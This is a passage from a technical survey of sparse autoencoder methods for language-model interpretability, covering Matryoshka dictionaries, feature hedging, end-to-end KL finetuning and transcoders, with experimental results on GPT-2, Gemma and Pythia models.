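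The first-letter test measures almost exactly the fault that the loss was designed to prevent, so other tests are better evidence of the latents' general quality. In two of these tests, researchers remove latents to see whether a concept can be isolated. In the first, they train a classifier on data in which profession and gender always coincide, then check whether removing the gender latents makes it classify professions correctly. In the second, they remove the latents for one class and check whether classifiers for the other classes still work. Matryoshka did considerably better than the six alternative designs on both. On sparse probing, it beat BatchTopK at every L0 and was the best of all the designs at low L0.

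The Matryoshka autoencoder's latents also overlapped less. The researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions themselves, to test how well a smaller set of shared directions could reconstruct them. For the largest dictionaries, the shared directions explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's decoder directions and 42% in Matryoshka's. Composite latents, such as one for "red triangle" built from "red" and "triangle", are therefore probably less common with the nested loss.

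The evidence on interpretability is weaker. In the main experiment, Matryoshka's automated interpretability scores were comparable to BatchTopK's. In the earlier run, scores were slightly higher for the early groups and slightly lower for the later ones. All were between 0.84 and 0.88, so the difference may be noise. None of these experiments tested whether people found the latents easier to understand or more useful in manual analysis, a limitation Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge.

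Matryoshka autoencoders showed no advantage in tests on a model trained to play chess. In chess, researchers can list features of the board in advance, then check how well latents match them and whether the latents can reconstruct the whole position. Matryoshka autoencoders did about as well as the other designs up to an L0 of 150 and somewhat worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues point out that this model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 uses a large share of the capacity. This may explain the decline at high L0, but not the lack of gain at low L0. Reducing absorption of first letters evidently does not guarantee better recovery of features in general.

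### Could one simply reorder an ordinary dictionary?

After training, one can also discard a nested dictionary's later groups and run the smaller autoencoder that remains, which saves compute. But one can shrink an ordinary dictionary too, by sorting its latents by importance and keeping as many as needed, because their order doesn't affect its output.

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares sorted TopK dictionaries with nested ones on the second layer of Gemma-2-2B. The nested dictionaries had prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. In ordinary TopK dictionaries, a minority of latents accounted for most of the importance, which fell roughly as a power law except among the least-used latents. Sorting latents by average squared activation gave better reconstructions than sorting them by how often they fired.

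The nested dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately at every size, and they better preserved both the language model's performance and the similarities between activations. But the sorted TopK dictionaries had more interpretable latents, so someone who needs a smaller dictionary mainly for inspection may do well to cut down an existing one, which requires no new training.

Peter and Søgaard's nested dictionaries also reconstructed activations better than separately trained TopK dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues instead found that separate BatchTopK dictionaries explained more variance than nested prefixes of matching size and L0. The two studies differed in layer, activation function and prefix sizes. Peter and Søgaard also trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as Bussmann and colleagues, so the benefit to reconstruction may not persist with longer training.

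A related design nests the number of active latents instead of the width of the dictionary. Researchers developed it for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. The design applies TopK several times with increasing values of k and adds up the reconstruction errors, so the few strongest latents must give a rough reconstruction that the others refine. TopK can select any latent at every level, so it doesn't reserve a short prefix for general features.

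### Feature hedging

A short prefix is a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries have a fault of their own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when a dictionary has no room for one of two correlated features, the latent for the other takes on part of its direction. This feature hedging is nearly the opposite of absorption:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
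| Part of the objective that favours it | Sparsity | Low squared error |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder excludes the specific feature, decoder stays correct | Encoder and decoder both include part of the specific feature |
| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Relation required between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |

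Hedging lowers the error for the same reason that mixing does when L0 is too low. Suppose a share q of S-words are "snake", and the only available latent fires at strength 1 on every S-word. If the latent adds s + tn, its squared error is (1 − t)² on "snake" and t² on the other words. The average error is lowest when t = q.

Chanin and colleagues tested this by training single-latent autoencoders on two features. When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of the first's occurrences, the latent included a component of the second about a quarter as large as its component of the first. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, since the mixed latent fired no more often than a pure one. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second. With merely correlated features, a dictionary of two latents learned both correctly, so the mixing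 was caused by having too few latents.

One experiment measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents came to represent, the old latents should shift along the new latents' directions by more than chance. The shift was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it remained above chance at every width tested, up to 65,536. A very low L0 also increased the shift in BatchTopK autoencoders, but much less than a narrow dictionary did.

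In one case, a new latent fired on style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files. The two latents are related as the theory predicts.

The first prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma dictionary had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was severe. Later groups can correct some of the resulting errors, but the early latents still contain mixed directions. The Matryoshka design therefore reduces absorption partly in exchange for more hedging.

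### Weighting the prefixes

Chanin and colleagues propose adjusting this tradeoff by giving each prefix's error its own weight. In the "snake" example, let the short prefix have weight w and the full dictionary weight 1. If the "snake" latent supplies whatever part of n is still missing, the tilt t that minimizes the loss is:

```
t = wq / (1 + w − q)
```

With q = 0.2, the weight has these effects:

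| Weight w of the short prefix | Tilt towards "snake" | Minimum extra loss if "snake" is absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary autoencoder) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 (standard Matryoshka) | 0.11 | 1 |
| Very large | 0.20 | Very large |

A lower weight reduces hedging but also reduces the penalty for absorption. In a toy model with one parent feature and three equally common children, Chanin and colleagues found that w = 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result. Hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so they can cancel. When the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise, 0.17, left some hedging towards the most common child and some absorption by the rarest. The formula gives the same pattern, since the tilt grows with q.

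Chanin and colleagues also tested weights on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and ten random seeds per setting. Each prefix's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives weights of roughly 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, did better than both a standard Matryoshka autoencoder and an ordinary autoencoder on sparse probing, feature splitting and one of the two removal tests, and absorption remained low. On the other removal test, which separates properties such as profession and gender, higher weights on the early prefixes did better. They could not fully explain why the two tests disagreed.

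Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried weighting each prefix in proportion to the number of latents it added. This brought the language model's loss close to BatchTopK's, but absorption and results on the profession-gender test got worse, so they kept equal weights. This is compatible with Chanin and colleagues' finding, because with Bussmann and colleagues' usual five groups, proportional weights would give the first prefix one-seventeenth of the full dictionary's weight, compared with the one-third that worked for Chanin and colleagues. A multiple of 0.75 therefore seems a reasonable starting point, though the evidence for it comes from one layer of one model.

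### Prefix sizes and dead latents

Bussmann and colleagues also varied the number of prefixes in shorter training runs of 200 million tokens. Three prefixes preserved more of the language model's performance than five but allowed more absorption. Ten reduced absorption slightly more than five but did much worse on loss recovered and automated interpretability. Five was a reasonable compromise. In that configuration, the first group contained about 3% of the latents, and each later group was roughly twice as large as the one before.

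Drawing the sizes at random for each batch, instead of fixing them, avoids sharp boundaries between groups. Random sizes gave similar results overall but slightly worse ones on sparse probing and the profession-gender test, and they may complicate training on several GPUs.

Another variant blocked gradients from the larger prefixes, so each early latent trained only on the smallest prefix containing it. At low L0 this reduced absorption further, but it worsened results on loss recovered, sparse probing and the profession-gender test. Hedging is a likely explanation, because blocking the gradients affects the early latents as if their prefix had infinite weight, so nothing limits how much of the later features they take on.

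The extra reconstructions increased training time by about 50% in Bussmann and colleagues' five-prefix runs. Peter and Søgaard reported that training steps took about 1.25 times as long with three prefixes and a decoder that computes only the active latents.

Dead latents need more attention when L0 is low, because the early groups supply most of the active latents. In the earlier Gemma run, with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the 32 active on an average token, and the last 18,432 for only 3. An average latent in the first group therefore fired about once every 105 tokens, and one in the last group about once every 6,100. Halving L0 would halve the last group's firing rate if the proportions stayed the same, and lower it further if the early groups' share grew.

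*HiPACE* (2026) gives a related argument for Matryoshka autoencoders with an explicit penalty λ for each active latent. As with a JumpReLU threshold, a latent should fire only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty. Once an early latent represents the parent feature, a child latent of strength α should therefore fire only if λ is below α². By this argument, the limit is lower than for an ordinary autoencoder, so specific latents would stop firing at a smaller penalty. The argument assumes that the early latent aligns with the parent, which hedging can prevent.

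The Matryoshka loss also includes the auxiliary loss that TopK uses to revive dead latents. Chanin and colleagues relied on this auxiliary loss when they added new latents to trained BatchTopK dictionaries. Their L1 autoencoders had no such term, and when the penalty was strong, most of the added latents quickly died until the researchers lowered the penalty and gradually raised it again.

It is better to record the share of live latents and the contribution to L0 for each group, because the share of live latents in the whole dictionary can hide a problem in one group. If many latents in the last group are dead, raising k or reducing the weights of the early prefixes should give the later latents more chance to fire. If the last group is alive but adds almost nothing to the reconstruction, a smaller dictionary would probably work as well. Low absorption is not a sufficient check, because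 a dictionary whose specific latents have all died has none left to absorb the general ones.

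## End-to-end training: optimising for the model's output

The autoencoders described so far are all trained to reduce squared error, which can favour variation in the activations that later layers don't use. End-to-end training instead inserts the reconstruction into the language model, as is done to measure loss recovered, and trains the autoencoder to keep the model's predictions the same.

### How squared error can choose the wrong direction

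Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 10 along the first, which later layers ignore, and a variance of 1 along the second, which later layers use. The dictionary has only one latent, which can reproduce either component exactly while the decoder bias replaces the other with its average of zero.

To measure the effect on the output, end-to-end training uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

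```
KL = Σ over tokens of p · log(p / q)
```

Here p is the model's original probability for a possible next token, and q is its probability with the reconstruction in place. Suppose the component the model uses sets the log-odds between two possible next tokens. When it equals 1.39, the model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the reconstruction sets the component to zero, both probabilities become 50%, and the KL divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or 0.19.

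| The latent represents | Mean squared error | FVU | KL divergence on this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ignored direction | 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| The used direction | 10 | 0.91 | 0 |

Squared error therefore chooses the ignored direction, and a loss on the output chooses the used one.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes a direction in GPT-2 small that is somewhat like the ignored one. Activations before layer 10 vary most along this direction, largely because the first token of each text has an extreme value there. Replacing this component at later tokens with its value from another text barely changed the model's output. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, smaller than for any of the other 29 leading directions. An ordinary autoencoder still reproduced the component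 faithfully, and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from the direction. An autoencoder trained end to end had only two latents in that cluster.

### Matching the output, or the later layers too

Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary ReLU autoencoder with two end-to-end versions:

```
ordinary:              ‖x − x̂‖² + φ‖z‖₁
output only:           KL + φ‖z‖₁
output + later layers: KL + φ‖z‖₁ + β · (average of ‖aₖ − âₖ‖² over later layers k)
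```

φ is the weight of the L1 penalty, aₖ is the original activation at layer k, and âₖ is the activation there after the reconstruction has passed through the intervening layers. Each training step runs the model once normally and once with the reconstruction, then sends gradients back through the later layers to the autoencoder. The language model's own weights stay frozen.

The output-only loss doesn't require the model to reach its predictions in the usual way. Suppose layer 8 normally reads a "France" direction and adds a "Paris" direction. An autoencoder at layer 6 could add the "Paris" direction itself. The final prediction might be the same, but the reconstruction would bypass the step that a researcher wanted to study.

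Training the autoencoder to match later activations discourages it from reaching the same output through different computations in later layers. The loss still omits the squared error at the autoencoder's own layer, so the autoencoder can drop variation there that doesn't affect later layers. But later activations also contain variation that doesn't affect the output, so this loss is less focused on what matters for the output than the output-only loss.

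### What the GPT-2 experiments found

The team trained dictionaries of 46,080 latents on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, using about 410 million tokens. These runs had roughly similar effects on the model's loss:

| Layer | Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 | 3 h 45 min |
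| | Output only | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 | 12 h 24 min |
| | Output + later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 | 12 h 30 min |
| 6 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 | 4 h 45 min |
| | Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 | 11 h 20 min |
| | Output + later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 | 11 h 24 min |
| 10 | Ordinary | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 | 5 h 19 min |
| | Output only | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 | 10 h 12 min |
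| | Output + later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 | 10 h 20 min |

Both end-to-end versions needed at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary autoencoder. At layer 10, the autoencoders are only loosely matched on loss, since the version that also matched later layers raised the model's loss by 18% more than the ordinary autoencoder did. At layer 6, that version had both lower loss and lower L0 than the ordinary autoencoder, so the saving there is more convincing. For a given L0 between 50 and 300 at layer 6, both end-to-end versions raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary training did. Results on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, were similar.

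Extra compute alone doesn't explain the gain. Braun and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders wider dictionaries or twice as much data, and neither change noticeably improved their frontier. The gain is less surprising given that end-to-end training optimises for the model's output and the score is based on that output. They reply that an explanation of a network should account for its performance, so performance is a sensible thing to optimise. That is reasonable, but optimising for performance makes the other tests more important for judging the latents.

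The finding that end-to-end training leaves fewer live latents is harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues count it as an advantage because a smaller dictionary then describes the whole dataset. But raising the learning rate also reduced the number of live latents in every version, and up to a point this did little harm to the frontier. The end-to-end runs mostly had larger gradients, so part of the difference may come from how training progressed.

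The concern about new paths was justified for the output-only version, whose activations at later layers differed much more from the originals than those of an ordinary autoencoder. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different decoder directions, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same output. When the loss included later layers, the errors there were close to an ordinary autoencoder's, and different seeds learned similar directions. That version is therefore the better of the two for studying the model's internal steps, despite its slightly higher L0.

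Both end-to-end versions also shrank their reconstructions. At layer 6, excluding the first token, reconstructions averaged 92% of the original activation's length with ordinary training, 56% when the loss included later layers, and 31% with output-only training. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each block reads it, so a short activation can still produce nearly the right output, but later blocks add their outputs at full size, which changes the balance between old and new information. Rescaling the activations before comparing them greatly improved the explained variance of the end-to-end versions, but it stayed below the ordinary autoencoder's at the layer where the reconstruction was inserted.

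The end-to-end dictionaries showed some signs of less feature splitting. Their latents were less similar to their nearest neighbours than those in the ordinary dictionary, by 0.04 in cosine similarity when the loss included later layers and by 0.17 with output-only training. In one group of latents, the ordinary dictionary had separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the dictionary trained with later layers had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. The pattern was not uniform, since the dictionary trained with later layers had many more latents for the token that separates documents.

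Braun and colleagues used automated interpretability scores to compare this version with ordinary training, on about 200 latents per dictionary. They found no clear difference at any layer when the dictionaries had similar L0. When the dictionaries had similar loss, the end-to-end latents scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The ordinary dictionaries in the second comparison had about twice the L0, so sparsity could explain the advantage. The scores are also weak evidence that the model uses a latent because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a feature that is easy to describe in words need not be one that the network uses.

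### A short finetune after ordinary training

End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as ordinary training on GPT-2 small, and the gap can be much larger in other settings. An ordinary run can stop the language model at the layer of interest and use the same activations to train several autoencoders. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) estimates that collecting activations for six autoencoders at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much compute with end-to-end training. This is the product of 4 for the extra passes through the model, 2 for running all the layers and 6 for not sharing activations. Shuffling activations from different texts usually helps training, but end-to-end training cannot do this because it needs whole passages in order.

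Karvonen's alternative trains an autoencoder on squared error and switches to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

```
loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL),    where α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL
```

α is recalculated from each batch to give the two terms equal size. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, α is 500 and the total is still 200. An existing sparsity penalty therefore keeps roughly the same relative weight. Karvonen found that squared error was between 50 and 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer, so a fixed α would need tuning for each setting. The learning rate starts low, at 0.00005, and falls to zero.

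A short end-to-end finetune removed 20–50% of the increase in the language model's loss caused by inserting the autoencoder. A comparison on Gemma-2-2B used TopK autoencoders with 65,000 latents, trained on 500 million tokens either end to end throughout or end to end for only the last 5%. The short finetune matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At k = 20 it did worse and had not fully converged. At k = 160, even training on squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training.

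In this "full" version, Karvonen's loss included squared error at the autoencoder's own layer, whereas Braun and colleagues recommended including it at later layers. The result shows that a short finetune can replace training on Karvonen's combined loss, but not whether it would also match a dictionary trained with the later-layer error.

The correction appears to be simple. Restricting the finetune to a rank-2 update still achieved more than half of the gain. Adding a small trainable network after the autoencoder achieved about 60% of the gain, but helped little once the autoencoder itself had been finetuned. Karvonen concludes that ordinary training leaves an error that several methods can correct. Another option is to finetune the language model around a fixed autoencoder. Finetuning the autoencoder worked slightly better and, more importantly, doesn't change the model that researchers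 want to explain.

The squared-error term is worth keeping during finetuning, because training on KL divergence alone gave almost the same loss on held-out text but much worse reconstruction.

### Did the latents improve?

Karvonen also finetuned published autoencoders for 15 million tokens and evaluated them on SAEBench, which tests how useful latents are. ReLU autoencoders improved substantially on sparse probing and on a test of whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others. They did worse on the two removal tests that Bussmann and colleagues had used for Matryoshka autoencoders. TopK autoencoders showed nearly the opposite pattern, though the changes were smaller and less consistent. They improved on the removal tests but declined on the fact-editing test and on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from the model.

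ReLU autoencoders may have had more to gain because they reconstruct less accurately and suffer from shrinkage. But neither explanation accounts for their worse scores on the removal tests.

Autoencoders trained fully end-to-end affected the language model's loss about as little as the finetuned ones but did notably worse on absorption, fact editing and both removal tests. Karvonen suspects this is because they were trained on neighbouring tokens from the same text. However, the squared-error autoencoders in this comparison were trained on the same unshuffled data, so the order of the data could explain the gap only if it harms end-to-end training more. Increasing the finetuning batch from 2 passages to 32 made little difference. Another possible explanation is that end-to-end latents follow the model's computation more closely but match human categories less well, though no experiment here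 tests that.

A short finetune therefore makes most sense when the reconstruction will replace the activation. In circuit analysis, for example, researchers trace which latents contribute to an output and treat whatever the autoencoder missed as an error term, which is often among the largest contributors. Finetuning should help by reducing this term's effect on the output, though Karvonen did not test this on circuits. For probing or editing, it is safer to keep the original autoencoder and compare it with the finetuned one on the intended task. Existing descriptions of latents also need checking, since finetuning changes both the encoder and the decoder.

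### End-to-end losses with newer designs

Google has used the method only in part of its later release. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained their JumpReLU autoencoders on squared error and then finetuned "a select few" end to end. Their loss lets the experimenter set the balance:

```
loss = (‖x − x̂‖² + αβ · KL) / (1 + β)
```

With β = 1 this is Karvonen's loss, and with β = 3 the KL term makes up three quarters of the total. McDougall and colleagues report no separate results for the finetuned models and don't identify them in their table of released models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the training methods without mentioning the end-to-end finetune. The release shows that the method is practical with JumpReLU, but provides no evidence that it made those autoencoders better.

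None of these experiments combines end-to-end training with a gated autoencoder. Each method alone roughly halved L0 at many sites compared with ordinary ReLU training, but the two reductions might overlap. Karvonen's results show that part of the end-to-end gain remains with TopK, which has no L1 penalty, so correcting shrinkage cannot fully explain the gain.

A fair test would train ReLU and gated autoencoders with both kinds of loss, using the same width, data and range of L0. It would need to report the model's loss, the share of live latents, errors at later layers and agreement between seeds. Researchers would also have to choose how to score the gate's auxiliary reconstruction. Scoring it by the model's output too would require another pass through the later layers, but leaving it unchanged would let squared error keep influencing which latents fire.

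### Preserving what a linear readout can find

A loss can also preserve information that researchers want to read from an activation, whether or not the language model uses it. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trains autoencoders so that a linear readout fitted to the reconstructions makes nearly the same predictions as one fitted to the original activations. The "decoder" in the title is this readout, not the autoencoder's decoder.

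Two autoencoders with equal error and sparsity don't necessarily keep the same properties equally readable. In a small example, two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One autoencoder reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. A researcher then fits a readout for a property present only in the first activation, using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. With Deshpande's settings, the readout's prediction for that activation is 0.50 on the original data, 0.69 on the first reconstruction and 0.50 on the second. For a property present only in the second activation, the results for the two autoencoders are reversed.

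The training loss adds the average change in such predictions to the squared error:

```
loss = ‖X − X̂‖² / ‖X‖² + γ · (relative change in readout predictions)
```

X contains a group of activations, and γ sets the weight of the second term. At each step, the method fits readouts for randomly chosen targets, so it needs no labelled properties. Squared error is still needed because rotating all the activations together would leave every readout's predictions unchanged, but the language model's later layers could not use the rotated activations.

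The random targets don't tell the autoencoder which directions the language model uses. In a simplified version of the problem, which limits the number of directions instead of the number of active latents, the loss from omitting a direction levels off as its variance grows, but omitting a higher-variance direction still adds more loss. With a ridge penalty of 1 in the same units, omitting the direction of variance 10 from the earlier example would add 0.83 to the loss, and omitting the direction of variance 1 would add 0.25. The autoencoder would still keep the higher-variance direction, which the language model ignores, unless the researcher gave targets along the other direction more than 3.3 times the weight.

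Deshpande tested the method with BatchTopK autoencoders after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using three matched pairs trained on 100 million tokens. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the change in readout predictions by 10.6–11.4%, with slightly lower squared error and almost the same L0. It did clearly better on about two thirds of random targets, while ordinary training did better on about 9%.

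Information can be readable without being usable by the frozen model. The new autoencoders gave a 1–2.6% lower KL divergence on ordinary text than standard ones, but accuracy was 0.9–2.4 percentage points lower on a task that requires the model to work out which of two people receives something. The method also did not make individual latents better detectors. In one pair of autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, classifiers using five latents did very slightly worse with the new autoencoder across 60 families of concepts.

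The new loss made each training step 21% slower on stored activations, but it takes less compute than full end-to-end training because it doesn't require running the language model's later layers. The benefit is modest, and the main evidence comes from one layer of a small model. A single pair of TopK autoencoders showed a similar improvement in readouts, with 0.8% higher squared error. Deshpande's JumpReLU runs were inconclusive because all of them missed the target L0 and around half of their latents died.

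## Transcoders: reconstructing what a layer computes

An autoencoder trained on an MLP's output can show which directions the output contains, but not how the MLP computed them. A transcoder approximates that computation by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) was the first detailed study of the idea, which others had proposed earlier.

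### From copying an activation to imitating a layer

The original transcoder has the same form as a ReLU autoencoder, with a different target:

```
z    = ReLU(Wx + c)
ŷ    = Dz + b
loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁
```

Here x is the MLP's input and ŷ is the predicted output. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage in transcoders too, and later ones often use TopK or JumpReLU instead.

An MLP is itself a network with one hidden layer, so a transcoder is in effect a wider MLP with a sparse hidden layer. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the transcoder's input and output remain dense. An active latent shows that the MLP is doing some computation related to a concept, but not which earlier concepts that computation uses. The paper's method trains one autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output, and adds a loss term that keeps the connections between their latents sparse.

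Transcoders also need a different initialization. An autoencoder whose encoder and decoder directions start out parallel already roughly copies its input, but a transcoder's target isn't its input. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) therefore initialize the decoder to zero, so the transcoder at first predicts the same output for every token. They also let the decoder columns have any norm.

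### A fixed weight between two latents

When researchers trace a circuit with autoencoders before and after an MLP, the effect of an earlier latent on a later one depends on the text. Suppose the MLP has one neuron, which computes ReLU(a + c − 2), where a and c are the activations of two latents before the MLP, and a latent after the MLP has the same activation as the neuron. When a is 1 and c is 0, raising a slightly doesn't change the later latent, but if c is 2 instead, the later latent rises by the same amount as a. The effect of a therefore depends on c, and a real MLP has thousands of neurons. Researchers could average the effect over many texts, but the result would depend on how often c was active in them and might not describe any particular text.

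Transcoders avoid this because they replace the neurons in between. An active latent i adds its decoder direction dᵢ, multiplied by its activation zᵢ, to the residual stream. A latent j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction wⱼ. Both steps are linear, so:

```
contribution of i to j = zᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ)
```

The dot product depends only on the trained weights, while zᵢ depends on the text. For example:

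```
dᵢ = (2, 1, 0)      wⱼ = (0.5, −0.2, 1)
dᵢ · wⱼ = 1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8

zᵢ = 3:      contribution = 2.4
zᵢ = 0.5:    contribution = 0.4
```

The weight of 0.8 is the same for every text, but it doesn't by itself determine whether latent j fires. If j has a bias of −1 and nothing else contributes, its pre-activation is 1.4 in the first case and −0.6 in the second, so it fires only in the first.

An autoencoder on MLP outputs cannot provide this weight. Its decoder directions can be compared with later encoders, but its encoder takes the MLP's output as input. Tracing a latent further back therefore requires going through the MLP's neurons, which makes the link depend on the text again.

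The formula covers only the direct path, so effects that pass through latents in intermediate layers have to be traced step by step. It also describes the transcoders, and applies to the language model only as far as they match its MLPs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the contributions are exact only if the attention patterns and the model's rescaling factors for the residual stream are held fixed.

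A latent may fire in response to earlier tokens, whose information reaches it through attention. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a head's attention to an earlier token by how strongly the information the head moves from that token activates the latent. They take the attention as given, so their method cannot explain why the head attended to that token.

The same approach works for the model's vocabulary. The dot product of a latent's encoder direction with a token's embedding measures how much that token would directly activate the latent, and the list of scores for all tokens is called a de-embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

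### Identifying a latent without reading the text

To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a latent in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small responds to without looking at any text on which it fired. They chose a token that activated it strongly and traced the largest contributions backwards.

Two first-layer latents contributed from the token itself, and their de-embeddings showed variants of a semicolon. Attention heads brought in information from earlier tokens. A latent for years such as 1973 was active one token back, a latent for surnames two tokens back, and one for an opening bracket six tokens back. The researchers identified the surname latent from its fixed weights, which connected it most strongly to first-layer latents for Eastern European and English surnames.

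They guessed that the original latent fires on semicolons in citations, and they were right. Its strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

The test was not fully blind, because first-layer latents mostly respond to single tokens, and knowing which ones are active reveals much of the text. The researchers therefore barred that information in six further studies. They also acknowledge that a few case studies are weaker evidence than a systematic evaluation would be.

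Researchers still use per-layer transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen used them to trace circuits in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model had active latents for "accountant" before it produced "an". Setting such latents to zero made the correct article less likely when it was "an", but had little effect when it was "a".

### The first comparison with autoencoders

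Fixed weights would be little use if transcoders were much less accurate or harder to interpret than autoencoders. To compare the two, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output autoencoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. At a given L0, the transcoders raised the language model's loss by the same amount or less, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. But the researchers chose the learning rate for the transcoders and reused it for the autoencoders, so better-tuned autoencoders might have matched the transcoders.

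They also rated 50 random latents of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which:

| Rating | Transcoder | Autoencoder on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but fires on a single token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The totals are too close to distinguish the designs, but the last row suggests that the transcoder had more latents that depend on context. For this test, the researchers trained the autoencoder on MLP inputs so that both encoders read the same activations.

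### The skip transcoder

When k latents are active, a small change in a plain transcoder's input can change its output along at most k directions. An ordinary MLP's output can change along many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, address this by adding a linear path that bypasses the latents:

```
ŷ = D · TopK(Wx + c) + Sx + b
```

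S is a full matrix with no sparsity constraint, and together with the bias b it computes an affine function of the input. If an MLP's output were half of its input plus a few sparse components, S could supply the half of the input and leave the latents to represent the rest. D and S start at zero, and b starts at the average MLP output.

Fixed weights still work with a skip path, because S is the same for every text. Suppose a skip transcoder lies between the two latents in the earlier example, and its S multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and the other two by zero. S turns dᵢ into (1, 0, 0), which adds 0.5 to the weight, for a total of 1.3. The drawback is that part of the MLP's computation now passes through a dense matrix that nobody has interpreted, and Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work. Anyone training a skip transcoder can at least remove the latents and measure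 how much variance the affine path explains alone. If it explains most of the variance, a high figure for the whole transcoder is little evidence of how well the latents work.

Paulo and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders and transcoders on MLPs in four language models, using 8 billion tokens. They had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe each latent from examples, and scored the description in three ways. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the latent fires on the highlighted tokens. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. Detection and fuzzing used about 500 latents per dictionary, and simulation used 50.

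| Model | k | Design | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Increase in model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | Autoencoder | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.28 | 1.10% |
| | | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 0.46 | 1.23% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.47 | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | Autoencoder | 78.4% | 72.7% | 0.35 | 0.49% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 89.5% | 83.8% | 0.51 | 0.43% |
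| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | Autoencoder | 77.2% | 71.7% | 0.34 | 1.50% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 0.44 | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | Autoencoder | 80.5% | 75.8% | 0.35 | 1.60% |
| | | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.44 | 0.53% |

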